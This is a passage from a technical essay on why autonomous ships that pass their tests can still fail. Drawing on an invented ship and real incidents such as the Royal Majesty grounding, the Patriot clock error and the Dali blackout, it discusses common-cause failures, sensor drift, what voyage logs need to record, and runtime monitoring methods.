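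The ship ran aground about 33 hours later, so the error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour, or 16 metres a minute. If a tester on such a ship had disconnected the antenna for five minutes during a sea trial, the position would have been wrong by about 80 metres, a small enough error for the trial to continue. To find the fault, the tester would have had to run the test for hours or check the status messages as well as the ship's track.

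The NTSB's list of contributing factors included inadequate international standards for designing, installing and testing integrated bridge systems, as well as inadequate training standards. The crew also missed warnings. According to Professional Mariner, the second officer took no action when a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead."

A silent sensor failure shows up as a slowly growing gap between two measurements that should agree. The Royal Majesty also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system that did not depend on satellites, and after the grounding its data showed the ship on the shoal. The satellite record alone would have looked fine. It might even have seemed suspiciously good, because a ship on autopilot in a crosswind normally wanders a little and corrects itself, but a dead-reckoned track shows none of the wind's effect.

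### When two sensors fail together

If the invented ship's two radars each fail on one voyage in 1,000, the ship loses both on one voyage in a million, but only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each radar's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, such as a fault in their common power supply. The probability of losing both becomes:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

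That is about one voyage in 20,000, roughly fifty times the rate for independent failures. If a fleet of twenty such ships makes 300 voyages each a year, one of them will lose both radars about every three years. If the radars failed independently, this would happen about once in 167 years.

Engineers call this common-cause failure and the shared 5 percent the beta factor. The first term accounts for almost all of the result, so adding a third radar on the same power supply would reduce the risk by less than 2 percent. Separate power supplies that cut the shared fraction from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the risk by nearly four-fifths.

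The right value for the beta factor depends on what counts as a failure. Five percent may be reasonable for breakdowns. If the failure is missing a small wooden boat that hardly reflects radar, the value could be close to 100 percent, because both radars get the same faint echo. A camera would help more than a second radar because it has different weaknesses, though heavy rain can impair both.

Trials are unlikely to reveal the shared cause. A thousand hours is about 50 of the invented ship's voyages, so the chance of a double failure during them is a quarter of one percent. If a double failure happens in service, its timing reveals the shared cause, because independent breakdowns seldom occur within the same second.

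### Parts that work separately but not together

Two components that each meet their specification can still cause a failure together if their developers interpreted a message differently. Suppose the ship's tracking software sends a speed of zero when it has not yet measured a vessel's speed, but the route planner, from another supplier, takes zero to mean that the vessel is stationary.

The crossing motorboat described earlier starts two miles ahead of the ship and two miles to its right. Given the correct speed, the planner predicts a close pass and turns the ship. Given a speed of zero, it calculates that the ship will pass two miles from a stationary boat, so it keeps the ship on course. The tracking supplier's tests would pass, because the software is supposed to send zero in this case. The planner's tests would also pass, because a ship has no reason to turn for a stationary boat two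 miles off its track. Only a test of both components together, with a newly detected boat, could expose the mistake.

The accidents with the US Navy's drone boats in the summer of 2025 may be of this type, though the evidence is thin. In one, during a test off California, a drone boat from BlackSea Technologies ran over a stalled one from Saronic, a competitor. Video shows the BlackSea boat hitting a wave just before impact and apparently continuing on its course afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

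In the other accident, on 23 June, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The Maritime Executive reports that a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software, and also blamed other software failures and human error. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. Two other anonymous sources told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The pause does not establish that L3Harris was at fault, and the company stood by its product.

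If the explanation is right, an investigator would find the evidence by comparing the logs on each side of the connection. Either log might look normal by itself. On the invented ship, the comparison would reveal a boat whose speed stayed at exactly zero while its position moved 154 metres in half a minute.

### One bad value that spreads

In September 1997 the US Navy cruiser Yorktown lost propulsion off the coast of Virginia. The Navy was using the ship to test automation that would let it sail with a smaller crew. *Government Computer News* reported in 1998 that a crew member had entered a zero in a database field. A program tried to divide by it, the database overflowed, and the failure spread over the ship's network to the consoles that controlled the engines. The ship was without power for about two and three-quarter hours.

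People still disagree about some details. Early coverage quoted Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer with the Navy, as saying that the ship had needed a tow into port. Navy officials denied this, and DiGiorgio later disputed the quotation. Some critics blamed Windows NT, while others blamed the application program, which should have rejected the zero. In all these accounts, nobody checked the value, and the network spread the effects to equipment that didn't need that value.

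Testers can easily miss this kind of fault because they tend to enter sensible values, and because a supplier who tests one program alone will see only that program crash. Suppose a technician on the invented ship enters a hull length of zero, and the program that calculates turning circles stops. This is a minor problem if the program runs on its own computer. If it shares a computer with the tracking software and crashes that too, the ship can no longer track traffic. A backup computer that reads the same database will crash in the same way, so the bad value is also a common cause of failure in both computers.

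Such a failure causes a burst of errors from unrelated components within a few seconds. The most urgent alarms, from the engine or steering, come from the components at the end of the chain. The earliest error message is usually more informative, if the computers' clocks agree closely enough to show which message came first.

### Errors that grow with running time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

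The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as one third does in decimal. The computer stored it in 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours this added up:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

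3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelled at about 1,676 metres per second, so it would cover about 570 metres in that time. The radar predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that part of the sky. With the clock wrong by this much, the radar searched the wrong place.

A steady clock error shouldn't matter much to a radar, because the radar predicts a target's movement from the difference between two times, and an error common to both cancels out. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, pointed out in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had earlier introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the old error no longer cancelled out and became dangerous.

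The designers expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. After eight hours, the timing error is less than 0.03 seconds and a Scud moves less than 50 metres in that time, so an ordinary day's testing would not reveal the problem.

The invented ship could have the same weakness if its crew restarted the computers every evening during the trials. Suppose the clock that stamps its AIS messages drifts from the radar's clock by 10 milliseconds an hour. After a 12-hour day at sea, the clocks differ by 0.12 seconds, in which time a ferry at 20 knots moves just over a metre. After three weeks of continuous running, they differ by five seconds, and the ferry moves 52 metres in that time, more than the 50 metres that the tracking supplier guaranteed. A thousand hours of trials in 12-hour days would never produce an error that large, but a single test that started with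 the clocks five seconds apart would.

The sign to look for is an error that grows with the time since the last restart and disappears after the next one. Such an error can be hard to diagnose because many people restart a malfunctioning computer before doing anything else.

### Changes after the tests

Test evidence applies to the ship and software as they were on the day of the test. Updates, wear and new routes gradually make it less relevant, often without any single change that looks important.

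An update can make the system worse in a situation that its authors weren't thinking about. Suppose the invented ship keeps turning for radar echoes that are really waves. To stop this, the developers change the software so that it needs an echo on five successive sweeps of the radar before it starts a track, instead of three. The radar sweeps once every 2.5 seconds. A large ship gives an echo on 98 percent of sweeps, and a small boat in waves gives one on perhaps 40 percent. If the sweeps are independent, the average time needed to start a track is:

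| Vessel | Three sweeps in a row | Five sweeps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Large ship | 8 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Small boat in waves | 1 minute | 6.7 minutes |

Tests against large ships would show fewer needless turns and hardly any delay. The developers would reasonably call the update a success, even though the hypothetical ship could now barely detect small boats in rough water.

An update may also fail to fix the problem it was written for. Waymo's new construction-zone software had been in all its driverless freeway cars for about three months when the autumn incidents began. Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. Its cars would stop for a bus and then drive on before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's school-bus update failed. Most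 of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo announced that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Wear can reduce safety margins for years without causing a failure. A radar's transmitter can lose power as it ages. By the standard radar equation, detection range varies with the fourth root of the power, so a radar at half power still has 84 percent of its range. Suppose the invented ship's radar, when new, detects the motorboat at three nautical miles. The two vessels close at 15.6 knots, which gives the ship about 11.5 minutes. At half power it has 9.7 minutes, and at a tenth of the power it has 6.5. If the ship must begin its turn six minutes before the closest approach, it has only half a minute to spare at a tenth of the power.

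People can get used to such a decline, as they did on one crewed ship. In March 2024 the offshore supply vessel Jack Edwards veered out of its lane at Georgetown, Guyana, and collided with a cargo ship. Its steering alarms had sounded frequently on the voyage from Louisiana. Its officers had noticed that the autopilot seemed to be "working harder" to hold the course, but they had heard that this was normal. The NTSB blamed the "normalization of degradations" and the crew's inexperience with the bridge controls, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2026). The trouble had started during major maintenance in the shipyard, so even a recently overhauled ship may no longer match its test record.

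An autopilot makes this sort of wear harder to see because it moves the rudder more to keep the ship on course. Engineers can look for this wear by comparing how much the rudder moves now with how much it moved in similar weather a year ago. The Maritime Executive adds that the Jack Edwards's systems had not logged the steering alarms.

A new route changes the mix of encounters, as the wind farm did, and may also take some equipment outside its design domain. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways was a similar change.

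### A requirement that left something out

Sometimes a system fails because its specification is flawed, even though every component meets it. In August 2024 a 45-foot motorboat on Lake Erie ran into a small uncrewed research craft at about 20 knots. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was a total loss, and the boat's operator had minor injuries.

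The craft was in an automatic holding mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It had no software for judging nearby traffic or avoiding a collision, according to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, so it would be wrong to count this as a misjudgement by an AI. The craft was also very hard to see, with about one foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves, and it had no horn or other sound signal.

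The motorboat had its radar and AIS off, which was legal for a boat of its size. Investigators thought the fibreglass craft would have given little radar echo anyway, although AIS would have shown its position. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, a pilot was supposed to be monitoring the craft from home, but its cameras were off. The NTSB concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and that the craft had no proper lookout.

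A test of the holding mode would measure how well the craft stays near its waypoints. The craft could get a perfect score, but repeating the test would not reveal that other boats couldn't see it, because the test didn't measure visibility. Schuler reports that the NTSB now wants NOAA to test its uncrewed vessels against the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet.

Less obvious gaps occur in systems that do react to their surroundings. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not necessarily stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May 2026, a Waymo car followed a traffic officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A rule to obey officers is incomplete unless it specifies how long an instruction lasts after the officer disappears from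 view.

The logs from this kind of failure look surprisingly normal. On the hypothetical ship, the sensors work, the commands follow from the inputs, and no component exceeds its limits before the collision. An investigator who finds nothing wrong in the logs should read the specification next.

The collision of the survey craft X18 with a crew transfer vessel off eastern England in September 2025 looks similar, but it is too early to classify. The uncrewed X18, less than five metres long, sank in a wind farm on a clear day with the sun low in the sky. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published in September, says the investigation is complete and a draft report is being prepared, but gives no causes. A confidential report to the safety charity CHIRP describes a crew who, steaming into the sun's glare, did not see a low-lying uncrewed craft near a wind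 farm, but CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* does not name the vessels, so it can't establish what happened to X18.

### Unforeseeable or only untested?

When a system that passed its tests causes an accident, the manufacturer's defence that nobody could have foreseen it is usually weak. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when Waymo launched its freeway service, one of its engineering directors acknowledged that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Closures had already caused trouble on a smaller scale in April 2024, when a Waymo car pulled over behind traffic cones near a San Francisco freeway ramp because its only other way out was the freeway, which it could not yet use without a human driver. Five more Waymo cars and some human drivers followed it into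 the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

The Patriot's error wasn't a surprise either. The US Army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks before the attack. It sent out corrected software, which reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Dead reckoning was a normal function of the Royal Majesty's receiver, and a zero in a data field is one of the first things a software tester learns to try.

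In the manufacturers' defence, testers had to choose from millions of combinations, and the one that mattered was clear only in hindsight. Engineers can also know that a hazard exists without having a test that covers it. Waymo's engineers could expect their cars to meet construction zones but could not predict a particular layout of cones next to a particular hazard. They made the problem a priority after 13 known incidents, and their cars still had 11 more that autumn.

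Testers may not know which of the invented ship's inputs will cause trouble, but they know the kinds of fault that can affect any input: it can be missing, frozen, late, wrong, or invalid but still in use. If the system has 30 inputs, these five conditions give 150 tests. Testing every pair of inputs under every combination of conditions adds 10,875 tests, which 100 computers can run in under two hours if each test takes a minute. A manufacturer who skipped those tests would have little basis for calling a disconnected antenna unforeseeable.

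Learned perception is the difficult case. D'Amour's results gave developers good reason to expect that two networks with equal scores would behave differently somewhere, but developers could not have learned from any list of inputs that one network depended on wakes. They could have compared several trained copies and sought out unusual boats. Even then, they might not have discovered what the network had learned until it was in use at sea.

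## Recording what an investigator will need

Investigators can use the traces a fault leaves in the data only if the ship recorded them. Suppose the example ship's only record is a voyage data recorder, a protected device that large ships carry to preserve accident evidence. After the ship fails to give way to the small boat, the recorder shows a steady course at 12 knots, the rudder amidships and no alarms.

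Many faults would produce this record. The radar may have received no echo from the boat, or received one that the tracking software discarded as a wave. The software may have tracked the boat but misjudged its speed. Or the route planner may have had the boat's correct speed but rejected a turn because of shallow water. Each fault needs a different repair, so investigators need a record of every step between the sensors and the rudder.

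### What the log must hold

| What to log | Question that nobody can answer without it | Does a standard recorder hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, raw or lightly compressed | Could the sensors detect the boat at all? | Only the radar picture as displayed |
| Tracks, with a confidence value for each | Did the software find the boat, and how firmly? | Only what the radar screen showed |
| Predicted paths | What future course did the planner assume for the boat? | No |
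| Manoeuvres considered, with scores and reasons for rejection | Was a safe turn available, and what ruled it out? | No |
| Commands to the rudder and engine | Did the system order a turn? | Yes |
| The ship's actual response | Did the ship turn as ordered? | Yes |
| Mode changes | Was the system or a person in control? | Not reliably |
| Alarms | What warning did the crew get, and when? | Some of them |
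| Operator actions | Did anyone change the course, mode or settings? | Voices on the bridge, but not every button press |
| Software and model versions | Which program made the decision? | No |
| Settings | What safe distance and other limits were in force? | Only what the screens showed |
| Synchronised time | Which event came first? | For its own data |

The log should include an entry for every radar sweep, even if the software found nothing in it. Otherwise a gap in the log could mean either that the sea was empty or that the program had stopped. The log should also record when each measurement was taken and when the message containing it arrived. If it records only the time of measurement, an investigator can't tell that a position report arrived 30 seconds late.

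Unsynchronized clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the officer takes the controls one second before the system would have ordered a turn, and the clocks recording the two events differ by two seconds. The log may then show the system's decision first, which would make a necessary takeover look unnecessary.

Engineers can identify the exact program a ship was running by logging a hash of the program file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. A version number isn't enough if a developer can change the program without changing the number. Engineers also have to keep the file itself, because investigators can't rerun a neural network from its hash. Keeping the file is especially important if a learned steering policy produces a course directly, without comparing alternatives. There are then no rejected options to log,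 so investigators would have to rerun the same network on the recorded inputs.

### The alarms nobody logged

The crew of the supply vessel Jack Edwards had come to accept its steering alarms as normal. According to the NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025), the second mate recalled "dozens" of alarms a day and found it hard to tell which were important. The voyage from Louisiana took two weeks, so there were probably several hundred. The vessel's partial record included none of them, so investigators could not review what kind they were or when they sounded. At 100 bytes per alarm, a complete list would have taken up less space than one photograph.

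The operating company's monitoring centre in Louisiana had a record of rudder responses as well as orders. A log of orders alone would not have shown that, when the chief mate ordered both rudders hard to starboard, the starboard rudder had reached only 34 degrees by the time the port one reached 45, and took another three seconds to catch up.

The centre also logged which of the two bridge consoles had control. From this log, the NTSB established that control had moved to the aft console for 57 seconds while the chief mate was still trying to steer from the forward one. The second mate could have moved it with either of two buttons or on a touch screen, and the NTSB did not establish which he used. On the invented ship, a log of every button press and screen selection would let investigators determine how control was moved.

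Some of the logged values may have been wrong. Workers had recently replaced the chain that drove the starboard rudder's position sensor. If they installed it incorrectly, the rudder could have pointed to port while the indicator showed it amidships. The echo sounder recorded at least eight feet of water under the keel, although the charted depth and the tide indicated that the vessel was in, or nearly in, soft mud. The invented ship should log its rate of turn as well as its rudder angle so that investigators can check one against the other.

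### Two ships, one recorder

On 24 October 2023 the cargo ship Verity collided with the much larger bulk carrier Polesie in the German Bight. Verity sank in about five minutes, and five of its seven crew died. It was 91 metres long, almost exactly the length of the invented ship. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) explains that Verity had no voyage data recorder because its gross tonnage was 2,601 and the requirement for cargo ships starts at 3,000. Investigators recovered no data from its other equipment.

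AIS data showed that at 04:23 the ships were on course to pass only 0.19 nautical miles apart 26 minutes later. The first solid evidence that Verity's officer knew about Polesie is a radio call at 04:50, five minutes before the collision. The officer died, and nobody can establish whether they had been watching Polesie for 27 minutes or had only just noticed it.

Polesie's recorder gave a much better account of events on its own bridge. Verity's AIS data had been available there since 04:10, but the officer did not see it because of the radar and chart display settings. The officer selected Verity on the radar only at about 04:52, when the ships were 0.83 nautical miles apart. A log of incoming messages alone would have made it seem that the officer had the information all along. The invented ship's log must likewise distinguish data that reached the ship from data that the planner used.

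Even a good recording could not show why Polesie's officer abandoned a turn to port that, by MAIB's reconstruction, would have avoided the collision. The officer gave no explanation, and MAIB concluded that he or she had felt compelled to obey an instruction from the traffic service ashore. Investigators can't question the software on the invented ship as they can an officer, so its reasons have to be in the log.

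Missing recorders are a common problem. MAIB counted 1,002 serious or very serious casualties among ships of 500 gross tonnage or more between 2002 and 2022. About a third of them (339) involved ships below the 3,000 gross tonnage threshold for carrying a recorder. MAIB recommended that the Isle of Man's registry propose lowering the threshold to 500 for ships on international voyages.

Owners also have to keep recorders working. The cargo ship BBC Africa had a recorder when it was in a collision in the Houston Ship Channel, but the recorder was out of order, according to gCaptain's *Micro Switch Failure Caused $1.1 Million Houston Ship Channel Collision, NTSB Finds*. Investigators got no audio or ship data from it.

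### What the Dali's recorder kept

The container ship Dali lost power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024, then struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) describes what its recorder captured:

| | Bridge sound | Ship data, such as position, speed and heading |
|---|---|---|
| First blackout, from 01:25:00 | Recorded, on battery power | Nothing for 58 seconds |
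| Second blackout, from 01:27:04 | Recorded | Recorded, on emergency generator power |

The recorder's internal battery powered the microphones but not the unit that recorded ship data, and the international standard did not require it to power both. Some instruments had their own backup power and were still producing data during the first blackout. The emergency generator had started by the second blackout.

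At 12 knots, the invented ship would travel 358 metres in 58 seconds. If its navigation computer had a battery and its logger did not, the computer could steer all that way with no record of its decisions. The logger therefore needs backup power that lasts at least as long as the navigation computer's.

The Dali's recorder captured only the bridge side of telephone calls, so the NTSB could not hear what the engine room told the bridge during the emergency. Similarly, if the invented ship logs only the messages its tracking software sends, investigators can't tell whether the route planner received them or how it interpreted them.

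Some important evidence was not in any log. Investigators eventually traced the first blackout to a loose wire in a switchboard. When they pulled the wire out to reproduce the blackout, two circuit breakers opened at once, but the switchboard's protection relays logged no trip. A log can miss a failure if it records only the events its designers classified as faults. Recording every second whether each breaker is open or closed would at least show when the power went off.

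The NTSB also had trouble getting the data out. The bridge console provided six hours of data, and the manufacturer's software could extract only about 36 hours. Engineers had to remove the memory and take it to the manufacturer's premises in Texas, where the full download took 36 hours. Converting six hours of sound produced 2,160 one-minute files. The recorder met the international standards, and the NTSB now wants those standards to require software that can export the data in open formats. Before the invented ship enters service, its owner should have someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer try a complete extraction.

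### The MASS Code's logging rules

Under section 9.10 of IMO's MASS Code, ships should keep logged data for at least 30 days. Each ship should have a means of protecting the data during an incident and retrieving them afterwards. Its flag state and accident investigators should get the data on request. If people ashore control the ship, their centre should keep its own data in tamper-proof storage.

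IMO also asks for enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decision-making. A standard voyage data recorder doesn't store enough for this, because it leaves out predicted paths and rejected manoeuvres. IMO doesn't specify which data to log, how often to log them, or how closely the clocks must agree, so a manufacturer could log only each chosen course and speed and call the record complete.

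The flag state can test such a claim before the ship enters service. It could pick ten encounters from the sea trials, give the logs to engineers with a separate copy of the software, and ask them to reproduce the ship's commands. If they can't, the logs are probably missing something that affected the decisions.

The Code also applies the voyage data recorder requirement to all autonomous ships within its scope. An autonomous ship of Verity's size should therefore carry a recorder, although a crewed ship of that size still doesn't have to. The Code is not yet mandatory, so for now whether the requirement applies depends on the flag state.

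Thirty days is also how long a standard recorder must keep its sound recordings. That is enough for investigating a collision, provided someone stops the recorder from overwriting the data. It is too short for studying wear that develops over a year or a fault that causes a failure once in ten years, so the ship needs to keep at least some of its data for much longer.

### A storage budget

The invented ship has two radars, each completing a sweep every 2.5 seconds. Suppose each sweep measures the strength of the echo at 2,000 distances in each of 2,000 directions, with one byte per measurement. Each radar then produces four megabytes a sweep, or 1.6 megabytes a second. Suppose the ship also has six cameras, each producing one megabyte of compressed video a second. The real rates depend on the equipment.

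| Data | Megabytes per second | Terabytes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two radars | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Six cameras, compressed | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Decision log: tracks, predictions, options, commands, responses, alarms and settings | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridge sound and radio | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.6** | **24.9** |

Twenty-five terabytes fits on a few commercial drives, so a ship owner can't reasonably object that continuous recording takes too much space. Copying it all at 100 megabytes a second would take almost three days, but investigators could copy the six hours around an accident in 35 minutes if the software lets them select by time.

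Uncompressed video from the six cameras, at ten high-definition colour frames a second, would take up 967 terabytes in 30 days. Compression saves nearly all of this space but can damage the evidence. If each camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels across, a six-metre boat one nautical mile away is only about five pixels long, and compression may blur it into the waves. Investigators could then wrongly conclude that the network could not have recognised it. One solution is to compress the video before the network processes it, so that the log holds exactly what the network received. This may make the network slightly worse at recognising boats, so developers would have to train and test it on compressed video too.

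The decision log would take up 6.3 terabytes a year, which is small enough to keep for years. The ship could send each day's log ashore in about two hours over a 20-megabit satellite link, so investigators would have most of the record even if the ship sank. Sending all of one day's data over the same link would take almost four days.

Suitable equipment for recording raw sensor data already exists, but making the data usable may be harder than collecting them. Ramesh and Pollachi Malaiyalaswamy (2025) describe a test vessel with cameras, laser scanners and a high-bandwidth logger in *Data-driven Development Framework for ADAS and Automation for Marine Applications*. They recorded raw data during real operations but had not yet processed them into performance measures, and they left time synchronisation for future work.

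### What triggers miss

A cheaper design keeps the last 20 minutes of sensor data in temporary memory and saves them only after a trigger, which might be an alarm, a human takeover or a pass closer than half a nautical mile. Other triggers could come from IMO's list of alerts, such as losing a backup system or approaching the limits of a critical system's design domain.

If triggers go off 20 times in 30 days and the ship saves half an hour of radar and camera data each time, that data takes up 0.33 terabytes. The decision log and sound, still recorded continuously, bring the total to about 1.4 terabytes, nearly 95 percent less than recording everything continuously. Saving half an hour for each of the roughly 411 encounters in that period would bring the total to 7.8 terabytes, still less than a third of the fully continuous figure.

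Most of these triggers work only if the navigation system has detected the other vessel. If the software fails to detect the small boat in both the radar and camera data, it creates no track, calculates no closest approach and raises no alarm. The ship may pass 100 metres from the boat and overwrite the only images of it 20 minutes later.

The saved recordings also give a misleading picture of the system's weaknesses. Suppose that in its first few years the ship mishandles five boats it has tracked and fails to detect five others. The triggers save recordings of all five tracked boats but only one of the undetected boats, which was recorded because the officer happened to see it and took over. An engineer with these six recordings would blame the route planner for most of the failures and spend the repair budget on it, although missed detections caused five of the ten failures.

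Triggers that don't depend on the navigation system help somewhat. A shock sensor can detect a collision, and the officer can have a button that saves the data. But the skipper of the small boat may not complain until two days later, when a triggered system will no longer have the data.

If the ship can't record everything, it should also save some periods at random. Saving one hour in 20 would take about 1.2 terabytes in 30 days. People ashore could search these hours for boats that the system missed and estimate how often it misses them, though any particular boat would have only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample. For the invented ship, continuous recording is the better choice. Triggers are still useful for marking data that the ship must not overwrite after 30 days.

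### Near misses, disagreements and takeovers

If the invented ship just meets its claim, it will fail about once every two years, so a log of failures alone would give its engineers very little to study. The ship should log each of its 5,000 encounters a year, including the closest approach and when the system decided to act. If the average closest approach fell from 0.7 to 0.55 nautical miles over a year, every pass might still be acceptable, but the engineers would have reason to look for a cause before the ship broke the half-mile limit.

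Disagreements between sensors can easily go unrecorded because sensor fusion is designed to resolve them. If radar places a boat 300 metres from its AIS position, the software may choose one position or combine the two, and a log of only the final track will show one boat in a plausible place. The log should include both positions and the weight the software gave each. A similar disagreement was the clearest sign of trouble on the cruise ship Royal Majesty.

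A log also needs to record the context of each alarm. In 2024 the crew of the bulk carrier American Mariner noticed intermittent steering alarms before the ship hit a navigation aid. They couldn't identify the cause because the rudder seemed to respond correctly, according to gCaptain's *Debris in Steering System Causes Bulk Carrier's $2 Million Collision*. Investigators later found that a motor controlling the steering pump had failed. A record of the motor's behaviour before and after each alarm might have helped the crew find the fault sooner.

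Human takeovers are hard to classify as system failures or needless caution, because nobody sees what the system would have done. The navigation software should therefore keep running in the background after a takeover, with its commands going to the log instead of the rudder. Suppose the officer turns the ship seven minutes before the closest approach, and the log shows that the software would have ordered the same turn 20 seconds later. If the deadline for turning was six minutes before the closest approach, the system would still have met it, so the takeover was probably unnecessary.

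This comparison becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre continues, because the officer's turn changes the situation the software is responding to. If the software orders no turn in the first minute after the takeover, it may have failed to detect the boat, or it may have calculated that the officer's turn had already solved the problem. An investigator can tell which happened only if the log includes the boat's track and the manoeuvres the software considered during that minute.

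## Detecting abnormal behaviour during a voyage

A ship that records enough data to explain a failure can also use that data to warn of one. A runtime monitor is software that checks during the voyage whether the navigation system and its inputs stay within stated limits. Many monitors look for anomalies, which are departures from the normal pattern that may or may not come from a fault. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) gives the example of an unresponsive backup system. An unresponsive backup doesn't affect the ship's course until the main system fails, so a monitor on the invented ship has to test the second radar regularly.

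### Limits on the design domain

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the design domain. If xᵢ is a measured condition and aᵢ and bᵢ are its limits, the system is inside its domain as long as

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every condition i

IMO expects every autonomous system to make this check. It also expects an alert when a critical system leaves its domain or is about to, and alerting in advance requires a forecast. Suppose visibility around the invented ship has fallen from four nautical miles to three in 20 minutes. If the trend continues, visibility will reach the two-mile limit in another 20 minutes, so an alert now gives the officer time to get to the bridge.

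Monitors can check decisions in the same way. *Integrating scenario- and contract-based verification for automated vessels* (Hake, Reiher and colleagues, 2024) reuses the contracts from the test phase as monitors in service. One example is a program that recognises head-on encounters. Two ships within two nautical miles are meeting head-on if their courses differ by 170 to 190 degrees and the other ship is within 10 degrees of dead ahead. A monitor checks the program's inputs and outputs against the contract, and a breach triggers a warning or a safety measure.

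The monitor that Hake and colleagues built for their overtaking tests gives a verdict of satisfied, inconclusive or violated. They suggest that a similar monitor could trigger a safety mechanism at sea. But the "violated" verdict comes only once the ship can no longer meet the requirement, which leaves less time to avoid a collision. A monitor in service needs an earlier limit. For example, if the invented ship must begin its turn at least six minutes before the closest approach, the monitor could give a warning if the turn has not begun at seven minutes.

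Engineers can easily check this kind of monitor, but it covers only the conditions someone listed, and it depends on accurate measurements. Suppose 14 vessels are within six miles of the example ship, but the navigation system misses four small boats and counts only ten. The monitor would then report that the ship is within its limit of 12 vessels.

### Disagreement between a model and a measurement

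A residual is the difference between a measurement y and the value ŷ that a model predicts, often as a fraction of the prediction:

r = (y − ŷ)/ŷ

Suppose a physical model of the invented ship predicts that 10 degrees of rudder at 12 knots will turn it at 30 degrees a minute, but the ship turns at only 24. The residual is −0.2. The cause might be worn steering gear, a faulty rudder sensor or a strong wind, and the residual alone isn't enough to tell which.

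The prediction can also come from a second instrument. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, an alarm set to sound when the satellite and Loran-C positions differed by one mile would have gone off about two hours after the antenna cable separated, and 31 hours before the grounding.

Residuals miss faults that affect both the prediction and the measurement. If the model of the ship's turning takes its speed from a faulty sensor, the prediction may be wrong by the same amount as the measurement. Refitting the model to recent data every month can also hide a fault, because the model's predictions then include the effects of gradual wear.

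A model learned from data can replace the physical one. Maione, Lino and colleagues (2026), in *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures*, studied a 16-cylinder marine diesel engine that was wrecked during a test when a bearing collapsed. They trained a program on data from healthy running to predict pressures and other readings from the engine's speed and power. In their analysis, the usual alarm at a 5 percent deviation came too late to save the engine. They therefore calculated how fast the residual (the difference between the measured and predicted values) was changing, and set the alarm threshold at the fastest change seen in a healthy run.

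For the water pump's pressure, this alarm was on from the start of the failed run. A standard anomaly detector switched between "healthy" and "faulty" for 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, before it stayed on "faulty". The early alarm could mean that the bearing was already failing, or only that this run differed from the healthy one in some harmless way. A single failure isn't enough to tell which, or to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Setting the limit at the maximum from a healthy run guarantees no false alarms on that run, but other healthy runs may exceed it. Maione and colleagues also averaged the readings over 300 seconds to reduce noise, which delays the response to a sudden change, even though they argue that a few seconds of warning can matter.

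### Slow drift

Some faults never produce a single alarming measurement. Suppose the invented ship's software normally loses the radar track of a nearby vessel twice a day. Four or five lost tracks in a day are nothing unusual, but several such days in a row may mean that the radar is weakening. The cumulative sum test adds up these small excesses:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the count on day n and k is the reference value. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long good period does not cancel out later bad days. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

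The reference value lies between the normal rate and the rate that engineers want to detect. If these are two and five lost tracks a day and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for independent random events, then

k = (5 − 2)/ln(5/2) = 3.27

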